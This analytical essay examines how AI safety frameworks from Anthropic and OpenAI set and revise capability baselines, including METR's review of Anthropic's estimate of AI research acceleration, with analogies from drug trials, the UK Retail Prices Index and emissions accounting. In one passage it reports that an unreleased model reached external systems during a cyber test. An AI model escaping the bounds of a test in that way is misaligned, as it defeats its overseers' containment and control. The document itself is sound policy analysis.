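The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers AI that could replace the scarce experts a team would otherwise need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds concern different weapons, but their baselines also have different dates, so help that a 2023 chatbot could already give counts as added risk under OpenAI's baseline but not under Anthropic's.

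Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a condition instead of a date. It is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI capabilities improving at double the baseline rate and automation is a plausible cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

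Under Anthropic's rule, a year in which AI did much of the research can't become the baseline for the next, which prevents one kind of drift. Suppose progress speeds up by 40% every year. Comparing each year with the one before always gives a speed-up of 1.4, which never reaches 2. Compared with the first year, the speed-up is 1.96 after two years and 2.74 after three. The rule still requires somebody to judge when AI's contribution became significant.

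OpenAI's High level for AI research concerns researchers' productivity, while Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress, and the two can differ greatly. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress through better methods alone would require finding those methods two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model their work would have to go four to nine times as fast.

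A dated baseline can also be hard to measure. OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement includes producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that "equivalent progress in 2024" took, sustained for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong post, objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". It also cites an Epoch AI estimate of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the pace of efficiency gains in training. If that is how long efficiency takes to double, a new doubling time of 1.6 months would be a fivefold speed-up from 8 months, near the middle of the range, but a 2.8-fold speed-up from 4.5 months and an 8.9-fold speed-up from 14.3 months.

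The 2021 and 2024 dates may not last. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cyber test. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. It is easy to lose a baseline in a rewrite without anyone noticing, because so much else changes. If OpenAI moves the 2021 date, it should classify a few existing models under both the old and new dates, so that readers can see how the move affects classifications.

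### Adjusting to what rivals have released

OpenAI's framework also allows its point of comparison to change. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described the provision as a response to competitive pressure. To use the provision, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

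The last condition allows a large drop in protection when a rival's safeguards are much weaker. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 81% and still be more protective than the rival, though 19 times as many dangerous requests would get through. The main limit therefore has to come from the condition on overall risk, which depends on what OpenAI assumes the overall risk would be without the change.

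Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy required safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and committed it to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it made the change because, if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of AI development.

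The policy partly protects against drift. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If this comparison with other companies plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic has also promised to match rivals' stronger safeguards in some circumstances, so the comparison can tighten its standard as well as loosen it.

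A reasonable argument for comparing a model with its rivals is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available, withholding one more model that has it protects few people and deprives users of the model's benefits. The argument is weaker when rivals released their models only because they reasoned the same way.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a developer allows each model to add at most 10% to the risk of the one before. After n models, the risk can be as high as

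original risk × 1.1ⁿ

| Model | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Fourth | 10% | 46% |
| Eighth | 10% | 114% |

If a safety case compares each new model only with the one before it and allows a 10% increase in risk each time, the eighth new model can pass and still have 2.14 times the original risk. A developer that releases four models a year could reach that level in two years. To keep the total increase to 10% over eight models, it could allow each one an increase of only about 1.2%, which is far too small for most safety tests to detect.

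Chance makes the drift worse. If the test has a standard error of 10 percentage points, a model that really adds 15% will appear to add 10% or less about 31% of the time. A developer who makes minor changes after each failure and tests again has a 67% chance of passing within three attempts if the changes don't reduce the risk and the errors are independent. The developer could reduce this problem by counting and publishing failed attempts.

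A better rule would have two limits, one on the increase over the previous model and one on the increase over a fixed starting point. With limits of 10% and 50%, the fourth model in the table would pass and the fifth, at 61%, would fail. The developer could still raise the 50% limit, but it would have to do so openly.

### When every model exceeds the baseline

A frozen baseline can fail in the opposite way. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time with 2021 tools, and a developer applies extra safeguards when a model raises that rate by 10 points. Three successive models raise it to 28%, 45% and 70%. All three exceed the 20% threshold, so the test doesn't show whether the third needs stronger safeguards than the first.

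The developer can fix this by adding a second line at 30 points and a third at 50, while still measuring from the 2021 baseline. OpenAI's Critical level is a similar second line above High, though it describes a different kind of capability instead of a larger score. Adding lines preserves the record of the total increase, which the developer would lose by starting again from the best models of 2026.

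The old baseline gets harder to measure over time, however. Researchers can forbid a control group to use AI, but they can't easily give it the internet of 2021 or find novices who have learned nothing from AI since then. A group tested today might do better or worse than one tested in 2021, for reasons unrelated to the new model. Developers should therefore run the control group early, on more tasks than they need at the time, and store the results. Similarly, if nobody recorded how long the projects of OpenAI's 2024 researchers took, the company will have to rely on the researchers' memories.

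### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a recent example of a safety judgement that depended on an estimated baseline. In August 2026 the company published a risk report covering February to July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

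METR read the private version as part of a longer investigation. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

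| Analysis | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Part of the uncertainty comes from the baseline. METR suggested two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the true earlier rate was 20% higher than measured, the acceleration factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

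The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that it was about 1.7 before Anthropic's recent internal models were added. Outsiders can't reproduce the higher figure from public models alone. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

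People already describe the baseline differently. METR's comparison period was 19 months, but Cotra, who works at METR and was not involved in the assessment, gives it as the twelve months before October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. These differences are harmless in a news story, but using a different baseline period could change a later measurement. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year during METR's 19 months and by 19 points a year afterwards. Extending the baseline six months into the faster period would raise its average to about 12 points a year and reduce the speed-up from 1.9 to under 1.6.

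In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism was fair. "Less than two" was accurate as a description of the central estimate, but it implied more certainty than Anthropic had, because 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of two and the uncertainty in METR's own measurement runs to tens of percent.

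Anthropic's public position then changed within days. In an early November filing for its stock market listing, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November it said in another filing that it had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

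Cotra thinks the observed evidence shows that the threshold had already been crossed. Nobody can settle that from the public figures, because the central estimate is 1.9 and the interval is so wide. Anthropic could still decide because its rule covers expected as well as observed progress. This seems a good feature in a safety threshold, because waiting until the lower end of the interval passed 2 would have meant acting long after the threshold was crossed.

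The distinction between a model and a rate of progress still matters for Anthropic's duties. Its policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. A finding about future models does not clearly trigger that rule for current ones, so Anthropic should state which of its commitments now apply.

Anthropic had also changed the threshold on 8 July, five weeks before the August report. Under the new wording, the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic argued that such a trend might continue without accelerating. It recorded this redefinition in the policy's changelog. The change probably made no difference here, since METR found that the overall pace had risen, but anyone comparing Anthropic's February and August conclusions would need to check which wording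 each one used.

### Correcting a safety argument already published

A safety argument has usually led to a decision, such as releasing a model, and the model may still be in use when someone finds an error in the argument. The developer therefore has to correct the document and reconsider the decision.

An estimate in a safety case can be wrong without changing the conclusion about risk. In the August case, METR disputed Anthropic's description of the speed-up but still thought the risk was low. The right correction is to add a dated note to the report that gives the new estimate and explains why the conclusion about risk stands, while leaving the old text readable. If the conclusion had depended on the speed-up being below 2, the release would have had no valid safety case until Anthropic produced a new argument.

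The direction of the error should also affect how quickly the developer acts. If the baseline was too high, the model looked safer than it was, and the developer should tighten safeguards as soon as the error seems likely. The developer can wait for confirmation before loosening safeguards because a baseline was too low. This approach will sometimes keep safeguards tighter than necessary, but it removes the temptation to accept favorable corrections quickly and study unfavorable ones at length.

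Anthropic has already revised one safety judgement retroactively. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and raised its risk rating for that period. Its policy requires it to review changes in safeguards since the last report, certain decisions to use models internally, and changes to its safety roadmap, but not estimates that turned out to be wrong. Adding these estimates would be a small change, and the August figure would be a good first entry.

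Outside reviewers need to keep old versions too. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and keeps both its original review and its updated one public. If METR had replaced the first review, readers could not have told whether Anthropic's argument was sound when the company relied on it.

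*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more systematic method. Developers would write safety cases in a form that software can partly check, with claims linked to measurable indicators. When an indicator passes a set limit, the software identifies the claims that depend on it, and people then revise those parts of the argument. The idea comes from industries such as self-driving cars, where engineers keep collecting evidence after a product is in use.

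For the August report, one entry would be "AI has sped up progress by less than a factor of 2", with the estimate and its uncertainty. If a new estimate were 1.9, with an interval reaching 2.8, the system would flag that claim and everything that relied on it. But this works only if someone has entered the baseline as a separate item. A system that tracks only the new model's results won't detect that the control group was unusually skilled or that the earlier rate of progress was wrong.

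In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it expected its first guidelines to change. It would be easier for OpenAI to record baselines separately now than to extract them later from hundreds of pages of argument.

### Drug trials and "biocreep"

Drug regulators faced the problem of drift decades ago. When an effective treatment exists, it is often unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. A slightly worse drug can pass and become the comparison for the next trial. Statisticians call the resulting decline over successive trials biocreep.

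Suppose 50% of patients recover from an infection without treatment and 80% recover with the original drug. The margin is 10 percentage points, so a new drug passes if its trial shows that it is less than 10 points worse than the drug it would replace. With 1,000 patients in each group, a new drug that is really 5 points worse than the original will pass about three times in four. If six drugs replace one another in turn, each 5 points worse than the one before, the last is no better than no treatment.

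*Bio-creep in Non-inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) reports simulations suggesting that bio-creep is rare in practice, except when the effect of the comparison drug changes between trials. Some new drugs are better than the old ones, which interrupts the decline. AI risk may be more likely to keep rising from one model to the next, because more capable models tend to be more dangerous without safeguards.

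The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dealt with biocreep by tying the margin to a placebo. Under its 2016 guidance, researchers use past trials to estimate cautiously how much the comparison drug improves on a placebo. They then choose a margin that preserves a good part of that benefit, often half in trials of heart drugs. Preserving half of a 24-point benefit gives a margin of 12 points. If the next trial can count on only the remaining 12 points, its margin is 6. Because each margin is only part of the remaining benefit, the chain can't reach the placebo.

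An AI developer could copy this by giving the whole series of models a fixed allowance of added risk and letting each model use at most half of what remains. As in medicine, the weakness is that the baseline may be out of date. The estimate of the drug's benefit over a placebo comes from old trials, and bacteria may have become resistant since then. A control group from 2021 may no longer show what people can do without AI.

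### Chains of medical devices

Most medical devices that need FDA review before sale in the US go through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market through the same process, so a chain of comparisons can run back to products from before 1976, when the system began.

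Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*. The DePuy ASR XL hip descended from 95 devices, including designs that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often, over more than five decades. The manufacturer did not have to test the new hip in patients before selling it. It recalled the hip in 2010, when British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

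Predicates can also be too old. The FDA reported in 2018 that nearly 20% of devices were cleared by comparison with a predicate more than ten years old. A new device can match a product from the 1990s and still be worse than what hospitals use today. So the process can lead to either drift or a stale baseline, depending on which predicate the manufacturer picks.

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended replacing the FDA's 510(k) process, which clears a new medical device by comparing it with a predicate, a device already legally marketed. The FDA kept the process and made smaller changes. Since 2019 manufacturers of some well-understood devices have been able to meet published performance criteria instead of comparing their product with a predicate. In 2023 the agency also drafted advice to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems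 or design-related recalls. The fixed criteria directly address drift over successive comparisons, but they are optional and cover few kinds of device. For AI, the equivalent of the 2023 advice would be a rule that no developer may compare a new model with one whose safety case has since failed.

### Waymo's human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. The human rate is an estimate that Waymo's researchers have revised several times. In the preprint of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues estimated that human drivers had 4.85 police-reported crashes per million miles. The journal version revised this to 4.68, which lowered Waymo's advantage from 57% to 55%.

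Other adjustments are larger. The US road safety agency estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, while Waymo has to report its crashes to regulators. Dividing the human crash rate by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the rate by 47%. Waymo also drives more on dense city streets than the average person does, so *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reweights the human data to match where the company's cars drive.

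The human rate for injury crashes rose from 2.8 per million miles in the 7.1-million-mile study to close to 4 in later releases, partly because of the reweighting and partly because the mix of cities changed. For a fleet with 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, this increase would raise the apparent advantage over human drivers from 71% to 80% without any change in the fleet's driving. The adjustments are sensible, but they benefit Waymo, and its own researchers made most of them.

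Waymo's remedy is to revise the benchmark retroactively and in public. It applies the current benchmark to all its driverless miles, not just recent ones, and publishes its methods and the crash data behind the comparison. An outsider who rejects the adjustment for unreported crashes can remove it and recalculate the result. Nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the 1.9 figure this way, because the scores of its internal models are not public.

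## How official statistics and climate accounts treat errors in binding figures

Waymo can recalculate its whole record because nobody's income depends on the old figures. Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI), by contrast, sets payments on government bonds, private pensions, student loans and rents. The statisticians who maintain it have said for more than a decade that it is flawed, and they plan to correct it in 2030.

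### How the RPI went wrong

To measure inflation, statisticians collect many prices for each kind of item, such as a woman's coat, and average the changes. For some items the RPI uses the Carli formula, which takes the ordinary average of the price ratios. Most countries prefer the Jevons formula, which multiplies the n ratios together and takes the nth root.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2018), which calculates the RPI, illustrates the difference with two products. One product's price goes from £10 to £12.50 and back, and the other's goes from £20 to £10 and back.

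| Period | First product | Second product | Carli | Jevons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.79 |
| Second to third | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.26 |
| Both steps multiplied | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.225 | 1.00 |

Both prices end where they started, but the Carli index shows a rise of 22.5%. This example exaggerates the problem in the RPI, which compares each price with the previous January's, so a price that falls and recovers within the year leaves no lasting error in the index. But Carli never gives a lower result than Jevons, and the gap widens as price changes become more varied. If one price rises 10% and another falls 10%, Carli shows no change and Jevons shows a fall of 0.5%. If the changes are 50% each way, Carli still shows no change, but Jevons shows a fall of 13%.

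Clothing prices vary a lot, partly because of sales. In 2010 the ONS widened its sample of clothing prices, mainly to correct an underestimate in the newer Consumer Prices Index (CPI), which uses the Jevons formula. Leyland writes in *The Retail Prices Index, Student Loans and the future of household measures* that statisticians thought the change too minor to test first. In the RPI, which uses the Carli formula for clothing, the change nearly doubled the formula's effect, from about 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year. For around 20 kinds of clothing, the Carli index showed prices more than doubling between 2010 and 2018, although the typical price had risen by about half at most.

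If the extra 0.4 percentage points a year lasts from 2010 to 2030, the RPI will end about 8% higher than it would have been. The RPI has other faults, such as using house prices to estimate what homeowners spend on major repairs. Altogether, it rises about 1 percentage point a year faster than CPIH, a version of the CPI that includes homeowners' housing costs.

### The 2013 decision to leave the formula alone

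In October 2012 the National Statistician, who heads the ONS, consulted the public on replacing the Carli formula for clothing or more widely. In January 2013 she decided to keep it. She accepted that nobody would choose it for a new index, but thought continuity was valuable to people with long-term contracts and government bonds. In March the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, withdrew the RPI's status as a National Statistic, a mark of quality. By then Britain was the only one of 28 European countries still using Carli in a national price index.

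Norgrove (2019), the Authority's chair, later recalled that leaving the RPI unchanged had wide support in the consultation. That is weak evidence that the decision was right, because pension funds had a strong reason to respond, while commuters, who were each losing only a little through higher fares, had less.

The ONS also began a parallel series, RPIJ, which was the RPI calculated with the Jevons formula. It ended the series in 2017, after a review found that RPIJ shared some of the RPI's other faults and had confused users.

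The Authority hoped that publicising the flaws would persuade people to stop using the RPI. Prospect's *There is no easy way to measure inflation*, an article from inside the statistics body, says this "was not working". Existing contracts still named the RPI, and the government still tied all its inflation-linked bonds to it. Critics accuse the government of "index shopping" because in 2011 it switched benefits and public-sector pensions to the CPI, which usually rises more slowly, but kept the RPI for student loan interest and rail fares.

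### Who gained and who paid

Holders of index-linked gilts, a type of government bond, gained from the 2010 change. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee put their extra interest at about £1 billion a year. That is plausible, since 0.4% of the roughly £233 billion of these bonds outstanding in 2010 is £0.9 billion. Taxpayers paid this extra interest, while commuters and people with student loans paid more through charges linked to the RPI.

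In January 2019 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee called it "untenable" to keep publishing an official statistic with openly admitted flaws. *Fix RPI or risk breaching statutory duty* warned that the UK Statistics Authority could be breaching its legal duty to protect the quality of statistics. The committee was more cautious about the Carli formula. It found broad agreement that the formula worked badly with the new clothing prices, but experts disagreed about other goods.

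The RPI was hard to correct because of a promise the British government made in 1981. When it first sold index-linked bonds, it told buyers that they could demand early repayment if a fundamental change to the index materially harmed them. All such bonds sold before July 2002 had this clause, and the last of them matures in 2030. A 2007 law let the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, veto any change that would trigger the clause. Leyland calls the result a "one-way ratchet", because statisticians could freely make changes that raised the RPI but not ones that lowered it.

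An AI developer and a customer could make the same mistake in a contract tied to a benchmark score by protecting only one side against corrections. A clause that treats upward and downward corrections alike would be fairer.

### The change set for 2030 and the court case

In February 2019 a new National Statistician gave the Authority's board four options: leave the RPI alone, fix only the clothing problem, bring in all of CPIH's methods and data, or stop publishing the index. He advised against fixing only clothing, because the other faults also had solutions. The board decided to ask for a law ending the RPI and, in the meantime, to adopt CPIH's methods.

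The Chancellor declined to propose the law. After a consultation that drew 831 responses, his successor refused to allow the new methods before the last protected bond matures. The Authority won't need the Chancellor's consent once that happens, and it has scheduled the change for February 2030.

HM Treasury and the UK Statistics Authority's *A Response to the Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index* (2020) explains that the ONS will join the old and new RPI methods with a chain link, which applies the new growth rate to the old level. If the RPI stands at 400 and the new method shows 2% inflation, the index rises to 408. This forward revision stops the excess from growing but does not remove what has already built up. Annual rates will mix the two methods for a year. For example, the rate for August 2030 will cover about five months of the old method and seven of the new.

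Many respondents wanted the new RPI to equal CPIH plus about 1 percentage point. Some cited LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark that banks replaced with a new rate plus an adjustment based on the typical gap between the two over five years. The Treasury and the Authority replied that LIBOR existed to set the terms of financial transactions, while the RPI was meant to measure inflation, and that there was no statistical reason for an adjustment. That is a good reason to keep the adjustment out of the index, but the government could have compensated bondholders separately and decided not to.

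Five pension funds, from BT, Marks and Spencer and Ford, challenged the change in court. The judgment by Holgate (2022), in *BT Pension Scheme Trustees Limited & Ors (R on the application of)*, records an estimate that the change had reduced the value of index-linked bonds by £90 billion to £100 billion. About 10.5 million people had relevant private pensions, mostly in RPI-linked schemes. By one estimate, they would lose 4% to 9% of their lifetime benefits, with women losing more on average.

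The loss to bondholders, £90 billion to £100 billion, is much larger than the £1 billion a year. It is the present value of removing a whole point a year from a larger stock of bonds, some of which run for decades after 2030. The £1 billion a year covers only the extra 0.4 points from the clothing change, on the bonds that existed in 2010. Most of the loss is a transfer to the government, which will pay less interest.

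A pension fund's loss depends on which index its pensions follow. If its bonds and pensions both follow the RPI, both fall in value, and the fund may be no worse off. If its pensions follow the CPI, only its bonds fall in value. The BT scheme estimated that the change reduced the value of its assets by £3.7 billion and of its RPI-linked pensions by £2.8 billion, which left it about £1 billion worse off.

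Holgate rejected the claim in September 2022. He ruled that Parliament had made the Authority responsible for the quality of statistics and had not authorised it to weigh winners against losers. BT Pension Scheme's *RPI Judicial Review update* (2022) reports that the trustees dropped the case after Holgate refused them permission to appeal.

The long freeze also changed who bears the cost of correction. Someone who bought a gilt in 2018 probably paid more for it because the market expected the extra point to continue. That investor received no windfall but will lose money when the extra point disappears, while earlier holders who sold have kept their gains. If the ONS had corrected the clothing problem in 2013, it would have taken back a recent gain, mostly from people who had received it.

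### A known mistake in a published inflation rate

The RPI's method can change for future figures, but the ONS never revises a figure it has already published. The UK Statistics Authority (2015) recorded that the RPI is exempt from the usual duty to correct errors promptly, because revisions would cause practical problems for people who use the index to adjust payments.

The ONS applied the same policy to all its main inflation rates in 2025, after the transport department sent it data that overstated how many vehicles were paying the tax rates for a car's first year. *Consumer price inflation, UK* (Office for National Statistics, 2025) reports that April's CPI inflation rate should have been 3.4% instead of 3.5%, and the RPI rate 4.4% instead of 4.5%. The ONS added a correction notice two weeks after publication, left the April figures unchanged, and used the correct data from May. The published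 CPI rate therefore fell from 3.5% to 3.4% in May, although the correct rate was 3.4% in both months.

The ONS did not estimate what the mistake cost people, but the cost was probably small for a single contract. Suppose a company pays £100,000 a year in rent, and its lease raises the rent each April by the CPI rate. The company pays £103,500 instead of £103,400. A year later, the annual rate calculated from the uncorrected index is about 0.1 points too low, which brings the rent back to roughly the right level, so the company overpays by £100 for one year. If the contract used only the April 2025 rate, the overpayment would continue.

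In December 2025 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a fuller policy. The ONS issues a correction notice if an error moves a headline annual rate by more than 0.1 points, but it does not change the published figure, whatever the size of the error. It says this avoids legal and financial disputes. Smaller errors in the same month count together towards the threshold, but errors that build up across months do not. This is a weakness because the accumulated error matters to anyone whose payments follow the index for years.

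### How the United States corrected an error in 2000

The US Consumer Price Index is also normally final when first published, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics made an exception in September 2000. Its *Revisions in January to August 2000 CPI Data* (2000) explains that software introduced in January 1999 had mishandled air conditioning in rented homes.

Suppose a landlord removes central air conditioning worth $50 a month but still charges $800. The tenant gets less for the same money, so statisticians should treat the new rent as $850 when comparing it with the old one. The software instead subtracted the $50 and recorded $750, which made inflation look too low. An analyst noticed the mistake in June 2000 while checking the records of one home.

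The bureau corrected the index for January to August 2000, mostly by 0.1 index points. It left the 1999 figures alone because the error in the overall index had never exceeded 0.1 points that year and the bureau avoided revising figures from far back. Before 2000, it had last revised the overall national index in 1974. It revised the index again in 2016 after using incorrect prices for prescription drugs.

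The 1999 error was too small to meet the bureau's materiality threshold, but it still affected benefits. The government rounds the yearly increase in Social Security, the main public pension, to a tenth of a percent, and the error reduced the December 1999 increase from 2.5% to 2.4%. Congress passed a law to make up the difference. The Office of Management and Budget gave agencies a corrected 1999 series and told them to use it to calculate what people had lost, although the bureau never revised the official series.

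In July 2001 the Social Security Administration raised the affected benefits and made a one-time payment for the previous 19 months. PLANSPONSOR's *Computer Glitch Nets Extra Social Security Check* reported that about 51 million people would receive payments, most of them about $19. At $19 each, the payments would have totaled nearly $1 billion. The article's figure of $50 million matches only one month's shortfall. The earlier payments remain in the records as correct, according to the Social Security Administration (2004).

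Congress thus compensated people without changing the 1999 index, so no one else had to reopen contracts. This worked because the government was the payer and could afford it. Not everyone benefited, though, as News on 6's *U-S inflation rate adjusted upward due to error* (2000) reported that the US Treasury said the revisions would not change interest on its inflation-indexed savings bonds.

### Why statisticians revise GDP

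The GDP revisions that complicate the scoring of forecasts follow a schedule. After its first estimate of each quarter, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes two more at monthly intervals. It then revises recent years annually and overhauls the whole series about every five years. Statisticians can collect most consumer prices before publishing an inflation rate, but waiting for all the GDP data would leave governments without an early picture of the economy.

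Users expect these revisions, and few contracts tie payments to GDP. In 2005, however, Argentina issued securities that paid holders extra if economic growth was high enough. The government later moved its GDP figures to a new base year and said that growth in 2013 had been too low to trigger a payment. In 2023 the High Court in London ruled that Argentina owed the holders about €1.3 billion.

### Two American poverty rates

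The US government still uses an outdated poverty measure as its official one and publishes a better one beside it. In the 1960s Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, set the poverty line at about three times the cost of a basic diet, because a 1955 survey found that families spent about a third of their income on food. President Johnson's administration adopted the measure in 1965, and the budget office made it the official standard in 1969. The government has updated the line for inflation since then, although food now takes up a much smaller share of family spending. The measure also counts only cash income before tax, so it misses food assistance and tax credits.

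In 1995 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences recommended a new poverty measure. The Census Bureau, working with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, first published the Supplemental Poverty Measure in 2011. It counts many non-cash benefits, subtracts taxes and necessary expenses such as medical costs, and adjusts for local housing costs.

| Year | Official poverty rate | Supplemental rate |
|---|---|---|
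| 2010 | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| 2021 | 11.6% | 7.8% |
| 2022 | 11.5% | 12.4% |

Temporary tax credits and pandemic payments kept many families out of poverty in 2021. When they ended, the supplemental poverty rate rose by 4.6 percentage points, while the official poverty rate hardly moved. Someone who looked only at the official rate would have missed the effects of both the aid and its end.

The government kept the old measure partly because replacing it would change who qualifies for programmes such as Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. Eligibility for these programmes depends on guidelines derived from the measure. In 2019 the budget office asked for comments on updating the poverty line with a slower-rising price index, and critics objected that people would gradually lose benefits. The government did not make the change.

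Statisticians can improve the supplemental measure more easily because it isn't used to decide who gets benefits, but for the same reason, improving it doesn't directly change who is eligible. A parallel series like this is a good way to inform people, but it doesn't correct decisions that still depend on the old number.

### Kyoto's fixed baseline

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions between 2008 and 2012, usually relative to 1990. The UK's share of the European target was a cut of 12.5%. UN experts reviewed its base-year emissions, which were then fixed at 779.9 million tonnes. Its allowance for the five years was

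0.875 × 779.9 million × 5 = 3,412 million tonnes

The treaty's rules did not let a country change this allowance during the period, even if it later improved its estimate of base-year emissions. A 1% overestimate of the UK's base-year emissions would have given the country about 34 million extra tonnes, worth about €340 million at €10 a tonne.

Governments had good reasons to accept such errors. Countries could sell spare allowances to one another, so a later cut to a seller's allowance might have left it without enough for its own emissions. Allowing revisions would also have given every country a reason to look for ones that increased its allowance.

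The freeze did not cover estimates of current emissions, which countries continued to improve. If a better method lowered a country's estimates by 2% for every year, its reported emissions would fall while its allowance stayed the same. The country would seem closer to its target without having cut its emissions.

The treaty also froze the factors that convert other gases into carbon dioxide. It counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on a 1995 assessment by the UN's climate science panel. By 2007 the panel had raised its figure to 25, but the treaty allowed revised factors only for later commitment periods. Suppose a country with a 10% target emits 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane, then halves its methane.

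| Methane factor | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 for both years | 101 million | 90.5 million | 10.4% |
| 25 for both years | 105 million | 92.5 million | 11.9% |
| 21 before, 25 after | 101 million | 92.5 million | 8.4% |

The country meets its target with either factor, but would miss it if the factor changed only for the later year. A retroactive revision would have been the most accurate, but it would have reopened targets that governments had already negotiated. The freeze also had an end date, since the second commitment period, from 2013 to 2020, used the factor of 25. The freeze on the RPI's formula had no end date, which made it easier to put off a correction.

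### Companies that recalculate their base year

The GHG Protocol is a widely used emissions accounting standard from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Under this standard, by contrast, companies that track their emissions against a base year recalculate that year's emissions after a significant merger, sale or change of method, or when they discover a significant error.

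Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in its base year, 20,000 of them from one factory. If it sells the factory and keeps the original base-year figure, it reports a 20% cut, although the factory pollutes as much as before under its new owner. If it recalculates the figure to 80,000 tonnes, it reports no cut. The company does not recalculate when it grows or shrinks without buying or selling operations, because those are real changes in its emissions.

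Companies buy and sell businesses far more often than countries change their borders, so a fixed base year would quickly become misleading. The GHG Protocol also doesn't issue tradable allowances, so one company can correct its base year without affecting anyone else's rights. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the confusion when successive reports give different figures for the same year.

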